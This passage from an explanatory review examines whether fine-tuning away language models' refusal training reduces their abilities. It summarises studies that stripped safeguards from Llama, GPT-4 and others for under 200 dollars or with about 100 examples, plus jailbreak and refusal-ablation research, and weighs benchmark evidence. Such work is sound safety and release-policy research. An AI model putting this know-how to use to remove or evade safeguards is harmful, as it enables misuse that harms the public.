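# What language models lose when fine-tuning removes their safety training

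## Safety training, its removal, and how a loss of ability is measured

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety training is the part of their training that teaches them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or running a fraud. A short further training run can undo it, using either harmful examples or identity-shifting examples, which contain nothing harmful but teach the model that it is an assistant that always obeys. Safety removal is any further training after which a model no longer refuses harmful requests, and a stripped model is a model that has undergone it.

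A model whose safety training has been removed answers more requests, but researchers who measured whether it also knows less, reasons worse or writes poorer answers have reached different conclusions. Some report almost no loss. Others report a loss that the usual tests miss, and a third group attributes the loss to poorly done fine-tuning and says that careful fine-tuning would avoid it.

### From base model to chat model

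The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. The expensive one is pretraining, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the next. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions of the same sort.

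Instruction tuning makes the base model usable. Developers show it requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (reinforcement learning). Safety training uses the same two methods, but the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Developers often mix instruction tuning and safety training. Either way, the model has most of its knowledge before it is trained to refuse. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model lacks the knowledge itself, but this safeguard fails in different ways from refusal.

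### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning trains a model further, starting from its finished weights, on a much smaller set of examples. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the text in the examples, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the examples. With 10,000 examples in batches of 100, an epoch takes 100 steps.

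Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of hardware when the model is large. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added matrix product. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. After training, one can add the product into the original weights, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

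Neither method can be limited to refusals. The weights that produce refusals also contribute to arithmetic, grammar and answering the question asked, so training that changes them for one purpose can damage the other abilities. The loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Some studies use refusal ablation, which edits one direction out of the weights without any training, as a point of comparison.

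### Why the remaining ability matters

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues judge the safeguards of such models much easier to remove than those of closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, so the problem is not confined to open weights. Release is also irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find or keep another. Bengio and colleagues grant that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but they worry about the few who have both. In February 2026 they estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

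Anyone who downloads a model can therefore remove its refusals, and the risk added by releasing it depends on what it can still do afterwards. If removing the refusals also badly damaged the model's abilities, refusal training would offer some protection even after release. But if the model keeps its abilities, a low rate of harmful answers before release is no evidence that the released model is harmless.

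*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines compliance and ability in a single score. It multiplies the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A hypothetical model that complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of the questions correctly scores 0.04. If removing its safety training raises compliance to 95 percent and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.76. If accuracy also falls to 40 percent, the score is only 0.38, and measuring compliance alone would miss that difference. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a rough proxy, since a model may be worse at open-ended dangerous questions than at harmless multiple-choice ones.

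Dombrowski and colleagues also found that developers of open-weight models typically tested only the version with its refusals intact. At least one developer has since tested altered versions. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025 and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

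### Measuring compliance

The simplest way to measure a compliance rate is to search the model's answers for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as compliance, but this greatly overcounts compliance. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared this and other automatic checks with human judgement of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Five people rated 1,361 answers for how far each gave the user what a harmful request asked for. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the phrase search were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. The team also reran a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

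The remedy they proposed is the StrongREJECT score. A second language model reads the request and the answer and gives three marks: whether the answer is a refusal (0 or 1), how specific it is (1 to 5), and how convincing it is (1 to 5). After rescaling the last two to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal gets 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 for convincingness (0.5) gets 0.625. A fluent answer that is neither specific nor convincing also gets 0, because it is no more useful than a refusal. On average, these scores were only 0.012 higher than the human ratings. The method is still in use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, including one to give the higher mark when in doubt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the score to models that write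 out their reasoning first, but gives the judge only the final answer.

StrongREJECT consists of a set of requests and a scoring method, which are often used separately. The set has 313 requests in six categories, including non-violent crimes, violence, and disinformation and deception. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well in less than an hour, partly so that publishing answers would reveal nothing new. A high score on them shows that a model will write a full answer to an easy harmful question, but not how well it would answer a hard one. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the scoring method and wrote 1,111 questions of their own on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

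An average StrongREJECT score combines how often a model refuses with how well it answers. A model that refuses half of the requests and answers the other half perfectly gets 0.5, and so does a model that answers all of them with mediocre quality. A stripped model's score can therefore rise because it refuses less, even as its answers get worse. Researchers can distinguish these effects by reporting the three marks separately, but a harmful request remains a poor test of ability as long as the model might refuse it.

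Souly and colleagues avoided this problem with two experiments. In one, they took a model whose safety training someone else had already removed and gave it harmful requests reworded by 37 jailbreaks. Since that model answers regardless, any difference in score had to come from the quality of its answers. In the other, they applied the same rewordings to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that worked best against refusals tended to make the answers worse. The finding concerns the wording of prompts, not changes to weights, so it cannot be assumed to apply to fine-tuning, but it gave researchers a reason to check.

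### Measuring ability

Most tests of ability use harmless questions, so that a refusal is not mistaken for ignorance. The best known is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5 percent, and the estimate for experts in each field is 89.8 percent. The model does not have to write an answer, because the test program compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next output and counts the most likely one as the model's answer.

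That way of scoring suits studies of safety removal because it yields an answer even when the model's most likely output is a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues use it for this reason. It also means that a model can score well even if it can't write a coherent paragraph.

By 2024 the strongest models had clustered at 86 to 87 percent on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. It has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, with up to ten options each. About 83 percent of the questions have the full ten and the average is 9.47, so guessing scores slightly above 10 percent. The questions need more reasoning than MMLU's, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Doing so raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, though it tends not to help on MMLU. A program then searches the text for the final letter and picks an option at random if it finds none. A model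 that no longer states its answer in the expected form therefore scores closer to the guessing rate, even where its reasoning is sound. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a test suite for models with tampered safeguards, traced about 8 points of one model's fall on MMLU-Pro to wrongly formatted answers.

Other tests don't give the model answers to choose from. Grade-school maths sets such as GSM8K contain word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The grader checks only the final number, so guessing rarely works. Because an error at any step makes that number wrong, these tests measure whether a model can complete a short chain of reasoning without mistakes. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval set requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required word. They come closest to measuring what a model learned from instruction tuning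 rather than from pretraining.

Free-form answers usually have no answer key, so a second language model judges them. MT-Bench, for example, rates conversation this way. Dombrowski and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions before and after the removal of safety training. After fine-tuning, the ratings fell, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

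Few studies test the whole range of abilities. Hossain and colleagues use only MMLU-Pro for their main results. They justify this by showing that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10 percent or more, it also lowered scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding by 10 percent or more in 79 to 89 percent of cases. This is good evidence that a fall on MMLU-Pro means a broad loss, but it does not show how often the other abilities fall while MMLU-Pro scores hold steady.

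### Capability cost

Capability loss is how much ability a model loses when its safety training is removed. The absolute loss is the model's score before removal minus its score after, in percentage points. The relative loss is that difference divided by the score before removal.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, scores about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro in tests by Hossain and colleagues. If a version without the safety training scores 0.405, the absolute loss is 4.5 points and the relative loss is 10 percent. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a loss of 10 points would be more than twice as large as this loss of 10 percent.

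The example falls on a threshold used in the literature. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it answers more harmful requests and largely keeps its general ability. For each attack, they report the most harmful version whose relative loss on MMLU-Pro is at most 10 percent. Such a limit, called a utility bound, is useful because a search for the highest harmfulness score can otherwise select models that answer every request but have little general ability left. But the bound also guarantees that the reported losses are small, so they show that safety training can be removed with little loss of ability but don't measure the typical loss.

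Neither form of the loss corrects for guessing, either. Random guessing would score a little over 10 percent on MMLU-Pro. Subtracting that from the score of 0.45 leaves only about 0.34 or 0.35 that reflects ability, and a fall of 4.5 points is about 13 percent of that. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, the same fall from the same score would be 22.5 percent of the above-chance score. Papers rarely make this correction, which matters most for small models because their scores start close to chance and have little room to fall.

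A small measured loss may also be noise. Hossain and colleagues use 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. At an accuracy of 0.45, the sampling error on 560 questions is about 4 points either way (at 95 percent confidence), nearly as large as the fall in the example. With all 12,032 questions, it is under 1 point. Testing the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning removes some of the noise, and how much depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. Reported losses of a point or two on a small subset are best read as "no loss detected".

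### Compared with what?

Papers measure loss of ability against different baselines. Wang and colleagues measured 41.0 percent on MMLU-Pro for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 35.4 percent for its base model. If a stripped version of the chat model scored 38 percent, its score would be about 7 percent lower than the chat model's and 7 percent higher than the base model's. In this case, the choice of baseline determines whether removing safety training appears to lower or raise ability.

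Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much ability a person would give up by removing its refusals, which is measured by comparison with the safety-trained original. From here on, "capability cost" without further qualification means a loss against the original. Both scores must come from the same test set-up. For the same model, Wang and colleagues found 41.0 percent and Hossain and colleagues found 0.45, a difference about as large as the loss that a 10 percent utility bound permits.

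Comparing a stripped model with its pretrained base shows how much of the benefit of instruction tuning survives. If the stripped model performs no better than the base, it has lost everything it gained after pretraining along with its refusals, and stripping it had no advantage over starting from the base. However, the base model is a misleading baseline for harmfulness. Before any tampering, Hossain and colleagues measured a StrongREJECT score of 0.31 for the base version of Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, and 0.64 for its instruction-tuned version. After reading the outputs, they attributed the base model's lower score mostly to its poor grasp of instructions, which made its answers less useful.

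A helpful-only model is a version that a developer trains without refusals, usually for internal testing. Comparing a stripped model with it shows how far an outsider's removal falls short of what the developer could have built without refusals. A helpful-only model also helps show whether safety training reduced the original model's ability. If it did, the helpful-only model would outscore the original too, and a stripped model might recover part of the difference. Outsiders can seldom make these comparisons because developers tend to keep helpful-only models to themselves. The stripped model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues also answers harmful requests, but it is a weak substitute because its scores already reflect any damage from safety training or its removal.

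## The view that removal costs almost nothing

In 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2-Chat, a set of three chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It had trained them to refuse harmful requests. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired over 350 people for the first of three stages of safety training and spent several months on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

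By the end of the year, four papers had reported that a short fine-tuning run could undo safety training of this kind, and that the resulting models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. These papers are the main basis for the view that models lose almost nothing when their safety training is removed.

### Four experiments from 2023

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to remove the safety training from all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, with one graphics processor and less than 200 dollars. They withheld their training data and exact method to prevent copying, and did not say how many examples they used. To measure refusals, they wrote 783 harmful requests in seven categories, such as hacking, harassment and misinformation. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of these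 (95 percent), and the stripped version refused 5 (0.6 percent). The team searched the answers for refusal phrases, then had a person read all of the stripped model's answers and added any refusals the search had missed. They then tried 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training data. With these included, the stripped model refused 1.9 percent of all requests.

The same model's MMLU score rose from 62 to 63 percent. Its score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, rose from 82 to 83 percent. Lermen and colleagues also removed the safety training from Mixtral, an open-weight model from another developer, and its scores on the two tests each fell by 0.7 points. They concluded that their method "does not appear to hurt general performance".

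Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) covered more models and more kinds of ability in *Shadow Alignment*. They used full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples to remove the safety training from eight chat models, which came from five organisations and had at most 13 billion weights each. Then they asked the models 200 harmful questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had kept out of the training data. The share of questions the models answered rose from between 0 and 25.5 percent before removal to between 98 and 99.5 percent afterwards.

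Yang and colleagues ran six tests of general ability. The scores below are from three of them, which cover knowledge, grade-school maths and a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks. They are percentages before and after removal for seven of the eight models.

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.6 → 47.0 | 26.1 → 25.7 | 40.2 → 39.8 |
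| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 54.6 → 54.5 | 43.1 → 40.6 | 49.7 → 48.6 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 26.0 → 26.3 | 3.6 → 4.4 | 27.2 → 20.8 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 51.7 → 51.5 | 33.4 → 32.9 | 20.6 → 26.1 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 53.8 → 53.6 | 33.2 → 32.4 | 35.7 → 43.6 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 57.3 → 57.1 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 41.3 → 49.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 51.3 → 50.8 | 23.7 → 21.3 | 43.3 → 43.4 |

Knowledge scores change by at most half a point. Maths scores fall in six of the seven models, by up to 3 points. Reasoning scores change the most, but in both directions. Averaged over all six tests, no model in the table loses more than 1 point, and one gains 2.6. The team also had GPT-4 and an automatic scoring model judge answers to harmless requests from four published collections, and found no obvious difference between the original models and those with their safety training removed.

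Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, again for less than 200 dollars and again without publishing the number of examples. On a published set of 520 harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 99 to 2 percent. Those rates came from a phrase search, so they also hired three people to judge answers to the same 783 requests that Lermen and colleagues used, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The judges found that the stripped model followed about 99.5 percent of the requests in most categories and 90 percent of those for hate speech. On eight common tests of ability, it did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one. Three of the four people who wrote this paper also wrote the one on the 70-billion-weight model, so the two results are not independent.

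The fourth experiment used a closed model, GPT-4. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) worked with OpenAI to test whether customers could remove the model's safety training through the company's fine-tuning service. After fine-tuning on 340 examples, GPT-4 answered 94.9 percent of 59 harmful prompts, up from 6.8 percent. Its MMLU score fell from 82.0 to 81.3 percent, and it lost 2 points on both school maths and a set of exam questions. The largest fall was 3 points on WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The only score to rise was a measure of how informative the model's answers are, from 98.5 to 99.6 percent.

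Although four of the five scores went down, Zhan and colleagues had good reason to call the stripped model about as useful as the original. Removing GPT-4's safety training lowered its MMLU score by less than 1 point and left it 12 points ahead of OpenAI's next model down, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 69.0 percent.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest version of this claim, that every fine-tunable model has an "evil twin: equally capable as the original model". In the paper's tests of four OpenAI models, however, the MMLU score of one, GPT-4.1 mini, fell.

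### The argument, premise by premise

The papers don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Safety training changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.
2. A small amount of further training can undo that change.
3. Benchmark scores before and after removal are about the same.
4. So a stripped model is as capable as the original.

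**Refusal training leaves knowledge in place.** Gade and colleagues infer this from jailbreaks. If the right wording can get a harmful answer out of a model that normally refuses, the model must still have the knowledge behind that answer. They therefore expected safety training to be "a reversible process", and their experiment supported this. Yang and colleagues trained models on only a hundred examples, all in English, but two of the models also stopped refusing in Chinese and French, where compliance rose from under 20 percent to between 88 and 98.5 percent. Those examples can't have taught the models how to answer harmful questions in Chinese. It is much more likely that the models already knew how, and that the training removed a general habit of refusing.

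The broader idea behind the premise is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) introduced. According to it, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and the later stages teach it which style and format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* tested this with 1,000 examples.

Later work has challenged the hypothesis as a whole but given some support to the part about refusals. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models keep getting better at maths, coding and multi-step questions as they are trained on more examples after pretraining. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the shallow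 part of what a chat model learns after pretraining and add only that to the base model. This was enough to make the base model safe, but it still did worse than the full chat model on school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

If refusal is shallow, someone can in principle remove it without changing much else, which supports the view. But the premise covers only adding refusals. Removing them takes a separate training run, which can also damage deeper things the same chat model learned after pretraining, such as how to work through a maths problem.

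*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and proposes measuring the length of the program needed to get a given level of performance from a model. By that measure, pretraining makes strong performance possible, but getting the best performance from a pretrained model typically takes a program of megabytes to gigabytes. So a model can contain an ability that takes a long program to bring out. A model stripped of its safety training might likewise keep all its knowledge but become worse at using it.

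In experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning has been enough to remove safety training. Yang and colleagues did it with 100 examples and one hour on a graphics processor, whereas the safety training of the Llama 2 models had used about 100,000 examples. Gade and colleagues estimated that pretraining the 13-billion-weight model took about $553,000 of computing time, more than 2,700 times what they spent on removing its safety training. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024), fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples made two major models answer most harmful prompts.

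These figures all measure the number of examples or the amount of money used, but the argument depends on the change to the *model* being small. Training many times on the same few examples can still move the weights a long way. None of the four papers reports how far the weights moved.

On the tests that the teams ran, models scored about the same after fine-tuning removed their safety training. In every case where a team published MMLU figures in 2023, the change was at most 1 point. This agreement is impressive because the experiments included open and closed models, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and sizes from 7 billion weights to GPT-4.

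All four teams, however, set out to show that removal was possible. One good result is enough to show that, so they had no reason to look for runs that went badly. Their results establish that a person can remove a model's safety training with little measured loss of capability, which is what matters most for a skilled attacker, but they give little evidence of how much capability a model loses in an average attempt.

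The conclusion that the stripped model is as capable as the original assumes that the tests measure general ability, and that a model which does well on harmless questions does equally well on harmful requests. The second assumption is hard to check because the original model refuses harmful requests, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Gade and colleagues had one person rate the stripped model's answers to harmful requests, and the average was between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". The original scored close to zero because it refused. Neither score measures how well the original would have answered if it had been willing. A helpful-only version of Llama 2-Chat would have settled the question, but the team had no such model.

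People who hold this view can concede some of this, because their practical conclusion doesn't require the stripped model to be as capable as the original. Lermen and colleagues argue that once the weights are public, "safety training does not effectively prevent model misuse", and that developers should test for fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model. That would still be true if removal lowered scores by 3 points, or even 10. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that removal usually weakens the model so much that it is no longer worth having.

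### Scores that rise after removal

Some scores went up, but the rise that Lermen and colleagues found on MMLU is too small to suggest that safety training had been limiting the models' ability. Even if they used every question in the test, sampling error on the difference between two scores would be about 1 point either way, and they rounded both scores to whole percentages. Mixtral's fall of 0.7 points on the same test is also within that error, so neither result is evidence of a change in ability.

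On BIG-Bench Hard, which has several thousand questions, two Baichuan models gained about 8 points and InternLM gained 5.5, far more than sampling error would produce. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had restricted what these models could do and that removing it restored that ability.

That explanation doesn't fit the table well, though it may be true of some models. Before removal, the two Llama 2 models refused every harmful question in the test, so they should have had the most to regain, but their reasoning scores fell slightly. Falcon, which had been the most willing to answer, lost 6.4 points. Another possible explanation is answer format. The grader for these tasks accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, so a change in format can shift scores, as it does on MMLU-Pro. Yang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

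If removing safety training does restore some ability, that both supports this view and creates a problem for it. An unchanged score could result from a gain from lifting the restriction and an equal loss from the fine-tuning. The attacker wouldn't care, since the stripped model would still be as good as the original, but it would be wrong to conclude that the fine-tuning had done no damage.

GPT-4's score rose only on informativeness, because answers that avoid the question score lower on that measure and Zhan and colleagues had just trained the model not to avoid questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's informativeness score also rose, from 95.6 to 99.8 percent.

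### Mostly multiple choice

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, including both ability tests that Lermen and colleagues used, and MMLU and WinoGrande in the GPT-4 experiment. WinoGrande offers only two options, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. When GPT-4 fell from 85.1 to 82.1 percent, it therefore lost about 9 percent of its score above chance.

Zhan and colleagues included school maths problems, where a model must produce the answer itself. But GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 2 percent of them right before removal and 3 percent after. A score of 2 percent has almost no room to fall, so the test could not have detected a loss in that model.

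The maths results from Yang and colleagues are more informative, and they count most against this view. On a test of about 1,300 problems, no single model's score fell by more than sampling error could explain. But six of the seven models scored lower, and if scores were as likely to rise as to fall, six or more would fall only about one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence that models whose MMLU scores hardly changed became slightly worse at multi-step work.

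In the same paper, GPT-4's ratings of ordinary answers showed no obvious decline, which supports the view that removing safety training does little damage to a model's abilities. But people rarely need a model without safety training for ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues observe that writing malicious software takes expertise in programming and computer systems, yet none of their six ability tests involves writing a program.

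## The view that the real cost is hidden

The 2023 experiments used mostly multiple-choice tests, but people who strip a model of its safety training usually want it to write its own answers. The opposing view is that a stripped model can keep its test scores and still write worse answers, so a near-zero drop in those scores is not evidence that its capabilities are nearly intact.

There is good reason to expect benchmarks to miss some of the damage. On MMLU, a model only has to give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, so its weights can change somewhat without changing its answer. A written answer may run to hundreds of words, each of which depends on the words before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Small losses in accuracy can also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes a 50-step task about 61 percent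 of the time. If fine-tuning lowers its accuracy per step to 98 percent, a drop that would barely show on a typical benchmark, it completes the task only 36 percent of the time. The true effect could be much smaller, because real errors are not independent and models catch some of them.

### Unchanged accuracy, lower ratings

The main evidence from fine-tuning comes from the Safety Gap Toolkit. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion weights, making three versions of each. They trained one version on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, to represent a user who removes safety training on purpose. They trained the other two on 50 and 1,000 examples with only safe answers, to represent a user who weakens a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. They also used refusal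 ablation to make a fourth version of every model except the largest.

They measured each version's compliance with their own dangerous questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate its answers to the 100 trivia questions. They tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions, before and after harmful fine-tuning, and the trivia ratings out of 100.

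| Model | Biology accuracy | Rating: original | 51 harmful | 50 benign | 1,000 benign | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57 → 57 | 80 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 → 67 | 89 | 74 | 73 | 76 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 → 73 | 93 | 70 | 83 | 81 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83 → 82 | 96 | 85 | 85 | 88 | 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82 → 82 | 97 | 84 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85 → 85 | 97 | 92 | 91 | 89 | – |

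After harmful fine-tuning, accuracy changed by at most 1 point in biology and 2 points in the other two subjects, but every model's rating fell, by 5 to 23 points. The 8-billion-weight model's rating fell by a quarter, a loss that testing only its knowledge would not have shown. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the typical fall as 10 to 30 points, which is a little high for their own figures, since none of the 18 fine-tuned Llama models lost more than 23 points and six lost fewer than 10. The larger models generally lost less.

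Harmful content can't be the whole explanation, because the benign examples lowered the ratings too, and in the largest model they lowered them slightly more than the harmful examples did. The benign examples also removed many of the refusals. The 8-billion-weight model had answered almost none of the dangerous biology questions, but it answered 74 percent after training on 50 benign examples and 86 percent after 1,000.

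A model can lose its refusals without a large drop in its rating. Refusal ablation raised the same model's compliance to 98 percent, compared with 73 percent after harmful fine-tuning, and its rating fell by a single point. If losing refusals made answers worse, the ablated model's rating should have fallen most. The toolkit therefore supports a narrower claim than the one sometimes read into this view: fine-tuning can lower the quality of answers in a way that multiple-choice tests miss.

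Those tests did detect some losses. Dombrowski and colleagues ran the same experiments on Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After training on 1,000 benign examples, the 72-billion-weight model's accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 63 to 54 percent, and the 32-billion-weight model's fell from 61 to 53 percent.

### What 100 questions and one judge can establish

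A hundred questions are enough to detect the larger falls. Sampling error would be greatest if every answer got either full marks or none, and even then the error on the 8-billion-weight model's 23-point fall would be about 10 points either way. On the same assumption, the falls after harmful fine-tuning exceed the error in all the smaller Llama models and both 70-billion-weight models, but the largest model's 5-point fall does not.

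The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across the two families, all 33 fine-tuned versions got lower ratings than the models they came from. These are not 33 independent results, since the same judge rated answers to the same questions, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

It is less clear what the ratings measure. FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, describes the measure as generation quality "independent of truthfulness or appropriateness". Each trivia question has a known answer, but the ratings don't use it. A model that correctly names a Shakespeare play in two words could get a lower rating than one that names the wrong play in a fluent paragraph.

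Fine-tuned models tend to pick up the length and tone of their training examples. If the judge model favors the original model's style, it will give lower scores to a fine-tuned version that is right just as often. The comparison with refusal ablation can't rule out style as the explanation for the lower scores, because ablation doesn't train the model on examples whose style it could pick up. Adding a second judge would guard against one model's bias. Checking the answers against the key would be better, and would take little work because the key already exists.

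In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings showed no obvious decline, which suggests the opposite. The two studies used different models, questions, judges and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

Suppose, though, that the ratings reflect usefulness and that answers to dangerous questions lose as much quality as answers to trivia. The 8-billion-weight model got 73 percent of the biology questions right and complied with 73 percent of the dangerous ones, so its combined score on the toolkit's measure is 0.53. Reducing that by a quarter to account for the hidden loss leaves 0.40. The original model, which refused almost everything, scores close to zero. Under these assumptions, the stripped model is less dangerous than its test scores suggest, but still far more dangerous than the original.

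### Willingness and ability in jailbroken models

The idea that a model can become more willing and less able at the same time comes from research on jailbreaks. In 2024 Souly and colleagues used it to explain why jailbreaks scored so much lower on their measure, StrongREJECT, than in the papers that introduced them. Only two of the 37 jailbreaks they tried on GPT-4o averaged above 0.5. They argued that many jailbreaks get past the model's refusal but make its answers vaguer, less accurate or off the subject. Their experiments with a model stripped of its safety training and with harmless exam questions supported this.

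The tendency had exceptions. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 results for each request, GPT-4o's average rose to 0.95. A user who tried many jailbreaks could avoid most of the loss, at least on requests this easy.

Both experiments also left something open. In the first, a language model judged the answers to harmful requests, and nobody knew how good those answers could have been. The second had a proper answer key, but its questions were ones the model would have answered anyway. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to have an answer key and a real refusal together, which was to make models refuse harmless subjects:

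1. They chose subjects in which a program can check the answers: 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, plus competition maths for some tests.
2. They measured the original model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B got 93.9 percent of the maths problems and 79.2 percent of the biology questions right.
3. They made the model refuse the subject, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning it on thousands of refusals. The 70-billion-weight model then refused 99.6 percent of the maths problems with the instruction and 95.5 percent after the fine-tuning.
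4. They used an attack to break the refusal.
5. They set aside any questions that the model still refused and measured its accuracy on the rest.

The "jailbreak tax" is the relative loss of accuracy compared with the original model. It can be measured here because the model's score from before it learned to refuse is known, a comparison that studies of harmful requests can't make. Nikolić and colleagues also checked that the refusal training had not itself caused the loss. A model they had fine-tuned to refuse maths scored 84.6 percent on questions in the humanities and social sciences, against 83.6 percent before. Adding an instruction that cancelled the standing instruction to refuse also restored the 70-billion-weight model's full accuracy.

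For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention weapons or crime, without changing the arithmetic, until the model refused them. The baseline was versions that mentioned unicorns and magic potions instead, which are just as odd but harmless.

The worst attack reduced a model's accuracy in maths by 92 percent. A model that had solved 94 problems in 100 would then solve fewer than 8. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26 percent. Other attacks caused almost no loss, and an attack's success at breaking refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

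The tax excludes refused questions, so the remaining set may be easier or harder than the one used for the original score, especially where an attack seldom worked. The tax is also not adjusted for guessing. A model guessing at random would still get a quarter of the biology questions right, so its tax would be about 68 percent, compared with close to 100 percent in maths.

### How fine-tuning fared

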